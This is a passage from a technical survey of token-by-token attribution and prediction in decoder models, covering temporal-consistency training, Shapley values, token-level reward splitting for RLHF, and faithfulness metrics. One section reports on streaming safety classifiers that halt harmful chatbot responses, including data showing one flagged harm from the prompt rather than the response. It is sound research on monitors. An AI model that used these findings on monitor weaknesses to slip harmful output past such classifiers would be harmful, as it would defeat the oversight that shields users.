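During training, a positive review that begins with "Dull" raises the model's predicted probability of "positive" after that word, and negative reviews that begin the same way lower it. If 100 reviews begin with "Dull" and 15 are positive, the loss for that prefix is lowest at a probability of 0.15, which is the right answer for someone who has read only that word.

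This loss is noisy because most prefixes longer than a few words occur only once in the training data, and the one label attached to each depends on the rest of the text.

### Temporal consistency

Maystre and colleagues reduce the noise by using a relation between successive predictions. After a prefix, the next token $w$ could be any of many. The law of total probability gives

$$p(y \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{\le t})\, p(y \mid x_{\le t}, w) = \mathbf{E}\bigl[p(y \mid x_{\le t+1})\bigr].$$

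So the correct prediction now equals the average of the correct predictions one token later, weighted by how likely each token is. UiPath's *Learning to classify sequences one token at a time* puts this informally: "Your belief today should match what you expect to believe tomorrow." Suppose that after "Dull start." the next word has a 10% chance of being praise, which would make the probability of "positive" 0.7, and a 90% chance of being something else, which would make it 0.1. The probability now must be 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16. A model that gives 0.3 now is inconsistent with its own later predictions.

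The temporal-consistency loss trains each prediction towards the next one:

$$\ell_{\text{TC}} = H\bigl[\delta_y \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\le T})\bigr] + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} H\bigl[p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x_{\le t+1}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\le t})\bigr].$$

Here $H[q\,\|\,p] = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$ is the cross-entropy, $\delta_y$ puts all the probability on the true class, and $\theta'$ is a copy of the parameters that training treats as fixed. The label directly affects the training of only the last prediction, and it affects the earlier ones through the predictions after them.

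In practice, Maystre and colleagues mix the two losses. They start from the label at the end, $z_T = \delta_y$, and work backwards:

$$z_t = \lambda z_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x_{\le t+1}).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives training on every prefix, and $\lambda = 0$ gives pure temporal consistency. The table shows the targets for the example review, which is positive, with each word treated as one token and the "negative" logit fixed at 0.

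| Text read up to | Current probability of "positive" | Target, λ = 1 | Target, λ = 0.5 | Target, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.18 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| start. | 0.14 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Wonderful | 0.67 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| ending. | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the prediction after "Dull" moves towards 0.14 instead of 1, because the next word did not raise the model's prediction. The best values of $\lambda$ in the experiments were between 0.8 and 0.98, so the label still had a lot of direct influence.

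The idea comes from temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton described in 1988 and which is now standard in reinforcement learning. A program learning to estimate who will win a game from each position can wait for the result and then correct all its estimates. With temporal-difference learning, it instead corrects each estimate using the next one, which is based on more of the game. A classifier that reads a text token by token can learn the same way, with the class as the result. Maystre and colleagues adapted the method to several classes by replacing the usual squared error with cross-entropy.

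They also proved that this can save a lot of data in an idealised process. Each step has $W$ possible states, and every state is equally likely to lead to any state of the next step. With enough data, the squared error for a state at the first step is $W$ times smaller than with direct training, because the estimate uses all the sequences that later pass through the same states.

Texts don't share states in this way, because two different prefixes never turn into the same prefix. A table with a separate entry for every prefix would gain nothing from the method. The gain in a language model probably comes from the network treating similar prefixes alike. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't strictly apply in that case.

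### Results on complete texts, larger models and arithmetic

Temporal consistency came first or second in every row of the accuracy table. On complete texts, it beat ordinary training on all four datasets, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Plain training on every prefix did better than ordinary training on OHSUMED and Newsgroups, equally well on AG News and slightly worse on IMDB. Training a model to make usable intermediate predictions therefore causes little or no loss of accuracy on complete texts, at least with a model of this size.

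On OHSUMED, Maystre and colleagues also compared models of 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A model trained on every prefix had to be about ten times larger to match one trained for temporal consistency. The effect is large, but it comes from one dataset and from models that are small and old by current standards. No one seems to have repeated the text-classification tests on larger or newer models.

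Their other experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model from 2024, to check solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They had the model write 32 solutions to each training problem and kept one correct and one incorrect. Then they trained a classifier to predict, after each token, whether the finished solution would be correct. After eight tokens, the classifier trained for temporal consistency ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time.

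Early predictions like this save computation. Instead of writing $N$ complete solutions and picking the best, one can start $2N$, write ten tokens of each, drop the half predicted to be worse and finish the rest. This method needed 23–33% fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy.

Whether the trained models are consistent is less certain. Maystre and colleagues found that these models' predictions changed less from token to token than those of models trained on every prefix. That measures smoothness, and a useless model that always predicted the overall class shares would be perfectly smooth. A better check is whether one can predict the direction of the next change. *Martingale Score* (2025) runs this check on language models' reasoning by regressing the change in a model's belief on its earlier belief. If the beliefs are consistent, the slope is zero. The same regression would work for a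 text classifier.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. Language models don't seem to have this property by default. Falck and others found in 2024 that language models satisfy it poorly, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on Bayesian prediction. Their work, like the definition in *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), concerns models that add their own sampled answers to the input, so the finding is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

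### What a change in the prediction would measure

Maystre and colleagues did not test attributions, and nobody appears to have compared SP-PI between a classifier trained at the last token and one trained on every prefix. What follows is an inference from the consistency condition.

Before a consistent model reads the next word, the expected change in its predicted probability is zero. In the "Dull start." example, the probability has a 10% chance of rising by 0.54 and a 90% chance of falling by 0.06, and these cancel. A word's score therefore measures how far the word moves the probability from its expected value.

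This can produce scores that look odd. After "a complete waste of", the word "time" is almost certain, so it gets a score near zero, however negative the phrase is. When "The" follows "Dull start.", it gets −0.06, although it is not a negative word, because the reviewer could have started praising the film at that point and didn't.

The result holds only for probabilities, but SP-PI as published uses logits. In the same example, the expected change in the "positive" logit is −0.23, even though the model is perfectly consistent. For the scores to measure new information, they should be differences in probabilities. SP-PI also doesn't specify what value to use before the first word, but consistency implies that it should be the share of texts in that class.

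A prediction on a masked text such as "Dull start. ... ..." depends on how ellipses affect the classifier, whereas the consistent prediction after "Dull start." is an average over the ways real reviews continue.

### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

A similar difference has divided researchers who work on Shapley values. There are two common ways to fill in the features outside a coalition $S$:

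$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbf{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbf{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The conditional version draws the unknown features $X_{\bar S}$ from cases that match the known ones, while the interventional version draws them regardless of the known ones. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) has an example of a model that outputs the first of two binary features and ignores the second. Suppose that each feature equals 1 in half of all cases, that the two agree in 90% of cases, and that both equal 1 in the case to be explained.

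| | Neither known | First known | Second known | Both known | Score of first | Score of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The conditional version credits a feature that the model never uses, because it helps predict one that the model does use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing and others object that this confuses association with causation. Aas and others object to the interventional version because it evaluates the model on cases that never occur. Frye and colleagues give the example of a person who has never married but is listed as a husband.

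Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, so that ranking suits an applicant who wants to know what to change. In another, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it spread credit over correlated genes, including some the model had left out.

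Applying the consistency condition repeatedly, up to the end of the text, gives

$$p(y \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathbf{E}\bigl[p(y \mid x_{\le T}) \mid x_{\le t}\bigr].$$

This is the conditional value of the prefix. The probability changes in a consistent model are therefore the asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues, with all the weight on the order of the text. Frye and colleagues also use the conditional value.

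They also share the drawback. Suppose a review opens with the name of a director whose films usually get good reviews. The probability of "positive" rises at the name, even if the name hardly affects the output once the input includes the reviewer's opinion. Leave-one-out would then give the name a score of about zero, because it removes the name from the complete review.

The credit for the name is correct for someone who wants to know where a review's verdict first becomes apparent, but misleading for someone trying to find out why the classifier got a review wrong. Chen and colleagues think explanations are mostly used for the second purpose. If so, temporal consistency makes intermediate predictions more meaningful but may make SP-PI worse at what most people want from it.

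### Safety classifiers that read a response as it appears

Some recent safety classifiers depend on good predictions for unfinished texts, because they have to stop a chatbot's harmful response before the chatbot finishes writing it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one with a head that classifies every token of the response. Developers of such classifiers have to decide the correct label for each prefix. *SentGuard* (2026), which works with whole sentences, labels a prefix safe if the response has not yet become harmful, and unsafe otherwise.

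In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) instead train their classifier, StreamGuard, to forecast how harmful the finished response will be. For each training prefix, they sample 16 continuations from four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, have another classifier rate how harmful each resulting response is, and use the average rating as the target. This average estimates the same kind of expectation as temporal consistency, but does so by sampling possible endings. They reject copying the final label to every prefix because that would mark openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe.

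The two kinds of target would lead to different attributions. Kavumba and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A forecasting model should already give this opening a high score, so SP-PI would attribute the prediction to it. A model that detects harm already present may still classify the opening as safe, and SP-PI would then attribute the prediction to the instructions that follow.

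The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe responses by the end of the first harmful sentence, compared with 89.9% for the Qwen3Guard model of the same size. This doesn't show that StreamGuard's scores rise in the right place, because a flag that comes too early also counts as on time, and in 91% of the responses the first harmful sentence opens the response.

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, come closest to testing whether such scores rise at the right words. They trained a head on Qwen3.5-0.8B at every token of 478,532 responses, with labels that switch from safe to unsafe where the harm begins. They tested it on 332 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, with one response that turned harmful partway through and one that never did.

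The classifier flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe response, which suggests that its predictions depended mostly on the prompt. In the harmful responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm, so SP-PI would have credited words unrelated to the harm.

Training at every token had failed because of the data. In 98% of the unsafe training responses, the harm began at the first token, so the label rarely changed within a response and the classifier could guess it from the prompt alone. A classifier that reads an assertion before a document, like the one Kariyappa and colleagues trained, could similarly guess the label without using the document if some assertions sound false on their own.

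Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 new responses. Each safe response had a harmful counterpart to the same prompt, and about half of the harmful ones started harmlessly. For the released version, they averaged the weights of the old and new models, which raised the mean F1 score on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6. But averaging undid some of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round, it lowered recall on where harm begins from 72.6% to 47.6%, while raising the F1 score from 76.3 to 81.0.

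## Splitting a reward model's score among tokens

Developers also use decoders with an added head as reward models. A reward model reads a prompt and a chatbot's answer and outputs a single score, which estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers normally read this score only at the last token. They then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

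The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people preferred one of the two. If $R(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the training loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, give the preferred answer a probability of 0.88. Scores of 12 and 10 would do the same. As *Poolwise* (2026) points out, adding any number that depends only on the prompt leaves every comparison between answers to that prompt unchanged, so a score of zero has no particular meaning.

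### A reward for every token

A single score at the end doesn't tell the chatbot which parts of a long answer were good. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, therefore give each token its own reward:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

This is the same subtraction as in SP-PI, with a quality score in place of a class logit, and it needs no retraining either.

One of their examples is the prompt "Was Walt Disney the original creator of Mickey Mouse?" Suppose the chatbot replies "Yes, he was." and the reward model gives the scores below (invented numbers).

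| Part of the answer | Score up to here | Ordinary reward | RED reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 0.3 | | |
| Yes, | 0.9 | 0 | +0.6 |
| he | 0.7 | 0 | −0.2 |
| was. | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| (end-of-text marker) | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Total | | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The RED rewards add up to 0.8 − 0.3, the final score minus the score for the prompt alone. Li and colleagues argue that subtracting the prompt's score is harmless, because it lowers the total by the same amount for every answer to the prompt and so doesn't change which answer is best.

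The prompt also provides the starting value that SP-PI lacks for an ordinary text. If the reward model adds the same arbitrary number to every score for a prompt, including the score for the prompt alone, the subtraction removes it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) uses the same formula but sets the score of an empty answer to zero. "Yes," would then get 0.9 instead of 0.6, and the 0.9 would include any arbitrary number the model adds for this prompt.

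### The origin of the method in games

Li and colleagues took the idea from *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a method for games in which the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict the total reward at the end of a game, updating the prediction after every step, and rewards each step with the change in the prediction. In the Atari game Bowling, with the score withheld until the end, this moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. Across 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, made learning faster on 32 and slower on 20. Final scores were higher on 29 and lower on 23.

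They proved that the ideal reward for a step is the change in the expected final total. Once a step has received this reward, the expected reward from all later steps is zero, so the program can evaluate an action by its immediate reward alone. Temporal consistency gives a classifier's predictions the same property.

They also considered dividing the total with integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation. They preferred differences between predictions because the other two methods use information from later in the game, which can make the rewards more variable.

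RED leaves out an important part of RUDDER, which trains its LSTM to predict the total reward at every step. RED uses an ordinary reward model, which learns only from complete answers. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warned that prediction errors can create spurious rewards at steps where nothing relevant happened. They chose an LSTM partly because its consecutive predictions rely on the same memory, so their errors tend to cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. Ordinary reward-model training does nothing to make the errors at neighbouring tokens similar.

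### Results with language models

Li and colleagues tested RED on question answering and on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from LLaMA-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares PPO with the ordinary reward, with RED and with an attention-based alternative described below. "Score" is the average reward model score. "Lead" is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost when GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning.

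| Task and model | Score, ordinary | Score, attention | Score, RED | Lead, ordinary | Lead, attention | Lead, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.455 | −0.428 | **3.475** | +2.0 | −3.0 | **+39.0** |
| Questions, LLaMA3 | 3.965 | 2.482 | **5.625** | +12.5 | −24.5 | **+13.0** |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | – | **4.504** | **+6.5** | – | +5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.151 | **0.222** | +15.0 | +21.5 | **+33.0** |
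| Summaries, LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.682 | **1.986** | **+59.5** | +57.0 | +57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | – | **1.668** | +31.0 | – | **+44.0** |

RED raised the reward model's score in all six cases, so it clearly helped the chatbots learn to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The results were less clear when GPT-4 judged the responses. RED's lead (wins minus losses) was much larger than ordinary training's with LLaMA on both tasks and with Qwen2.5 on summaries, but about the same in the other three cases. On questions with LLaMA3, for example, RED won more of its comparisons than ordinary training did (44.5% against 38.0%) but also lost more (31.5% against 25.5%). All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 comparisons each, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a difference.

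The gains were smaller with RLOO, a simpler learning algorithm than PPO. LLaMA's score rose from −0.079 to 0.253 on questions and from 0.202 to 0.205 on summaries.

A third task used one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmfulness, and RED split both scores. Li and colleagues ran this task only on the two LLaMA models. The best result came from LLaMA3 with a method that adjusts the weight on harm during training. Helpfulness rose from 15.363 to 16.571 and harmfulness fell from 0.033 to −0.102. With fixed weights, LLaMA3 became less harmful but also less helpful. With RLOO, LLaMA became more helpful but much more harmful, and the share of safe answers fell from 44.2% to 37.0%.

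### Splitting by attention

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the final score among the tokens in proportion to their last-layer attention weights. Every share has the same sign as the total, so a good sentence in a bad answer gets a penalty.

On question answering, this did worse than ordinary training with both LLaMA models. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't capture how much each token contributed to the score. But Chan and colleagues had found the opposite in their own tests, which also included an equal split among all tokens:

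| Task and model | Ordinary | Equal split | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | **8.32** |
| Summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | **9.18** |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion) | 5.78 | 6.44 | **6.55** |

(The numbers are average rewards during training. In the first task, the reward was a sentiment classifier's "positive" logit minus its "negative" one.)

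Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, got mixed results on a similar dialogue task. Attention gave an average test reward of 6.24, against 5.94 for ordinary training, 5.91 for Shapley values and 5.86 for LIME. Yet when GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers with those of the untrained model, Shapley values and LIME won about 54% of the time and attention 51%. If training results measured how faithful an attribution method is, the ranking would depend on the task and the judge. (Koo and colleagues also pass the scores through a softmax before using them, which removes the signs of the Shapley values.)

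### Why better training doesn't show that the scores are faithful

There is a more basic reason not to treat training results as evidence of faithfulness. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one can add a certain kind of extra reward without changing which behaviour is best. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. (This version leaves out discounting of later rewards.) For a chatbot, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far. RED's rewards equal the ordinary reward plus $F$ if $\Phi$ is the reward model's score for every unfinished answer and zero for a finished one.

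The theorem holds even if the potential is inaccurate. Suppose the reward model had scored the unfinished answers "Yes,", "Yes, he" and "Yes, he was." at −2, 3 and 1. RED would give rewards of −2.3, +5.0, −2.0 and −0.2. These rewards make no sense as an explanation, but they still add up to 0.5 and leave the best answer unchanged.

Chan and colleagues also use the theorem for their method, although their potential depends on the finished answer and not only on the text so far. Their conclusion still holds without the theorem, because each chatbot's expected total stays the same if the token rewards for every complete answer add up to the original score. *RREDCoT* (2026), which splits rewards among segments of a model's reasoning, explicitly requires the rewards to add up in this way and notes that several recent training methods violate this condition.

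The theorem concerns the best possible chatbot, and real training may never reach it. A good split can speed up learning and a bad one can slow it down, so training results do contain some information about the split. But several experiments suggest that it is not much:

- In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, the equal split achieved 0.66 of the 0.77 gain from attention, although it contains no information about which tokens mattered. (On film reviews the equal split did worse than ordinary training, so the placement of the reward mattered there.)
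- Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total the same. Even when the noise varied as much as the rewards themselves, RED still beat ordinary training on question answering.
- Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use gradients to estimate how much a reward model's score for a reasoning step would change if a neutral token replaced each token. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks was 50.6% when all tokens in a step got the same reward, 52.6% with signed token scores and 53.8% with unsigned ones.

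The last result makes it especially hard to read the scores as explanations, because the model learned more from the unsigned version, which discards whether each token helped or hurt. Under that version, a token that strongly lowered the score of a good step gets a larger reward than one that had no effect. Wu, Tan and colleagues suggest that the cause may be an imbalance between positive and negative scores within a step.

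Training and explanation also call for different scores. A chatbot has to choose each word before it knows the later ones, so it makes sense to judge the word by how it changed the expected result at that point. Scoring words in text order is therefore right for training, although it is a limitation when SP-PI explains a finished classification.

### Checking the token scores directly

The scores for unfinished answers may not mean much. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a reward model can minimise the usual training loss and still give unfinished answers arbitrary scores. For example, it could output zero until the last token, in which case RED would return almost the same reward as ordinary training.

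Nikulkov tested how often real reward models pick the preferred answer of a pair, using their scores either at the last token or halfway through each answer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The last two columns show reward models trained to make their intermediate scores predict the final one, using the temporal-consistency method of Maystre and colleagues or Nikulkov's own variant.

| Starting model | Last token, ordinary | Middle, ordinary | Middle, temporal consistency | Middle, Nikulkov |
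|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 64.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 71.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 86.3% | 88.7% |

The first half of an answer evidently contains a lot of information about its quality, but the ordinary reward models' scores there hardly reflect it. With Llama 3.1, the ordinary score also typically changed by about 3 from one token to the next, more than the gap of 2 that gives one answer an 88% chance of being preferred to another. Nikulkov's training reduced the typical change to about 0.25 with almost no loss of accuracy at the last token. If Li and colleagues' reward models were similar to the ordinary ones, many of RED's token rewards were mostly noise, even though using them improved training.

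Other reward models do better on unfinished answers. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) found that a Mistral-7B reward model's scores for partial answers were positively correlated with its scores for the complete ones. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports correlations rising from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third, but on only 50 prompts and with a reward model based on DeBERTa, an encoder. Anyone using RED's scores as an explanation should therefore first test their reward model on partial answers.

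In an example from Nikulkov, a chatbot asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers wrote 10 instead of 8. The ordinary reward model's scores were too noisy to locate the mistake. The retrained model's score dropped sharply at the 10, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

A larger test uses ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. Nikulkov's model, based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained only on whether final answers were correct, had an average F1 score of 44.9. Attention-based credit scored 24.7, and a much larger model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3. This is some evidence that attention is a poor guide to where a solution went wrong. But the test doesn't measure faithfulness, since a method can also score higher by highlighting mistakes that the reward model overlooked.

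Editing tokens is a better test because it shows how the reward model itself responds. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) corrupted correct solutions one token at a time and measured how a model that scores every token responded at each position. The scores were sensitive to where the corruption was, although the model was trained only on rewards for whole answers. But the paper warns against treating the scores as fully interpretable credit for each token, and the experiment didn't use a decoder-only reward model.

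Two methods edit answers to explain reward models in terms of broader qualities instead of tokens. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) rewrites answers to find changes that reverse the reward model's preference, though such a rewrite may not exist. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model add or remove one quality of an answer while changing as little else as possible.

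Nobody appears to have run the corresponding test on RED. One could replace "Yes," with "No," in the finished answer, or delete it, and compare the change in the final score with the +0.6 that RED assigned. The two could differ because RED, like SP-PI, leaves out a word's interactions with later words.

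## How faithfulness is measured, and what the measurements miss

Editing a text and comparing the result with the scores is also the usual way to test attributions of a class. In 2020, DeYoung and others introduced two standard measures of this kind. Let $r_k$ be the $k$ features with the highest scores and $f$ the probability of the predicted class:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_k = f(x) - f(r_k).$$

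Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when one removes the top features, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only those features, so a low value is good. *Explanation Bias is a Product* prints the correct formulas for both but describes them the wrong way round. Sun uses a coarser version that counts only whether the predicted class changes.

Both measures depend on $k$. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) deals with this by averaging the drop over all values of $k$:

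$$\text{AOPC} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)\bigr].$$

The word scores in the earlier example review (−1.5, −0.3, +2.5 and +0.5) add up to a "positive" logit of 1.2, which gives the full review a 0.77 probability of being positive.

| Features removed or kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, signed scores | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
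| Comprehensiveness, same scores without signs | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency, signed scores | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.13 |

Removing "Wonderful" cuts the probability from 0.77 to 0.21. If the ranking ignores signs, the next word removed is "Dull", which raises the probability again and lowers the AOPC from 0.51 to 0.35. Sufficiency is negative because "Wonderful" alone gives a probability of 0.92, higher than the 0.77 for the full review.

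No ranking of these four words could have an AOPC above 0.51 or below −0.06. These limits differ between texts and classifiers, so raw values are hard to compare. A normalised version, published by Edin and others in 2025, sets the worst possible ranking to 0 and the best to 1. The ranking without signs gets 0.71 on that scale. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies this version to six small decoders, but with only seven prompts.

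### Texts the model has never seen

Madsen and colleagues' objection to unfamiliar inputs applies to these tests too. Deleting "Wonderful" from the review leaves "Dull start. ending.", and the classifier's prediction may change because the text is odd as well as because evidence is missing. An attribution method could then score well by picking the words whose removal most damages the grammar.

Removing the same number of random words gives some idea of how much of the drop comes from damage to the text alone. But random words are often articles and prepositions, and losing these may disturb a classifier less than losing a verb.

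A test that uses unusual text isn't necessarily invalid. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a study of tabular data, argues that an unlikely input doesn't prove an explanation inaccurate, since someone may want to know how a model behaves on such inputs. The test inputs should suit the purpose, and for a classifier of film reviews the relevant inputs are mostly film reviews.

One remedy is to retrain the classifier. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and others proposed in 2019, masks the highest-scoring features in the data, trains a new classifier on what remains and measures the loss of accuracy. Masked texts are normal inputs for the new classifier because it was trained on them, but it is not the classifier one wanted to explain. If reviews tend to contain both "superb" and "wonderful", the new classifier can learn from whichever word is left, so accuracy may not fall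 even if the attribution was correct. Testing nine methods with five shares of masked words would also take 45 training runs.

Realistic replacements, like those ReAGent generates, keep the text fluent and avoid retraining, but the substitute word can itself influence the prediction. Replacing "Wonderful" with "Terrible" adds criticism as well as removing praise, and replacing it with "Great" removes hardly any praise. Averaging over several substitutes helps but requires more runs of the model.

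### Changes the model was trained to handle

Developers can also train a classifier to accept masks before testing it. Madsen and colleagues credit work from 2024 with adding masks during fine-tuning, and they extend the idea to all of training. Their Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on texts in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens were masked. A developer of an ordinary decoder classifier could add a mask token to the vocabulary and substitute it for random words in some of the training texts.

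Such training meets the validity condition in their 2026 definition of faithfulness. The other condition, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effects of a chosen set of changes within some tolerance.

Under this definition, the tolerance for SP-PI can be zero if the set contains only cuts that remove the end of the text. Cutting off the last three words lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their scores, provided that the classifier predicts from the last token of the text itself. SP-PI is then faithful for these cuts if the classifier's training covered prefixes, as training on every prefix does, but not if the classifier was trained only on complete texts.

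Deletions elsewhere in the text are harder, as the "not good" example showed, so a test of SP-PI has to include them. If the test only shortened texts from the end, SP-PI would get a perfect result on any classifier, including one with random weights.

### Soft perturbation

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all selected words alike, even if one has a score of 0.9 and another 0.3. Soft perturbation also uses the sizes of the scores. *Noiser* (2025) traces this method to Zhao and Aletras (2023), and *ReAGent* (2024) used it for decoders.

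One first needs scores between 0 and 1. To measure sufficiency, one keeps each token's input vector with a probability equal to its score and otherwise replaces the vector with zeros. To measure comprehensiveness, one removes each vector with a probability equal to its score. The two measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

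Each $H$ is the Hellinger distance between the model's output probabilities for the original and the changed text. It ranges from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with no overlap. $H_0$ is the distance when all the vectors are zero. For example, if $H_0$ is 0.8 and keeping the important words gives a distance of 0.2, Soft-NS is 0.75. Higher values are better for both measures.

The inventors intended this to answer the objection about unnatural texts. The answer is weak, because most decoders were never trained on texts with half their vectors replaced by zeros either.

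The comparison between methods also has a problem, which Huang and Chan (2026) set out to fix in *Grad-ELLM*. Suppose two methods rank four words in the same order, but one scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 and the other 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04. The sufficiency test keeps 2 words on average for the first method and 1.3 for the second, so the first will usually do better simply because more of the text remains.

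The differences in real data are much larger. These are the uncorrected results on IMDb film reviews with Llama:

| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat integrated gradients here, but they kept more than four times as many words.

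The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

In the four-word example, a target of 0.5 leaves the first method's scores as they are and gives $\alpha = \tfrac12$ for the second. Since the second method's scores are the squares of the first's, the two become identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. (In the comprehensiveness test, $\pi$ is the share of words removed, not kept.)

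The correction doesn't specify how to treat negative scores. One could rescale the example SP-PI scores so that −1.5 becomes 0 and +2.5 becomes 1, in which case the sufficiency test would always remove "Dull". If one instead dropped the signs and divided by 2.5, "Dull" would get 0.6 and usually stay. The two choices could give quite different results for the same explanation.

### What the corrected scores show

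Huang and Chan compared their own method, Grad-ELLM, with established methods and random scores on two prompted models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Three tasks were classification (IMDb, SST-2 and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage), and two were text generation. They did not include progressive inference in the comparison.

Grad-ELLM combines attention with gradients. At a given layer, the score of token $i$ is

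$$s_i = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Bigr),$$

where $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of the vector that attention reads from the token, $\lambda_i$ is a loosened version of the attention weight, and $w_c$ is the gradient of the output logit with respect to entry $c$ of the attention step's output. The loosening rescales the raw attention scores to between 0 and 1 instead of applying softmax, so more tokens get a substantial weight. Negative contributions become zero, so the method can't identify words that oppose a class.

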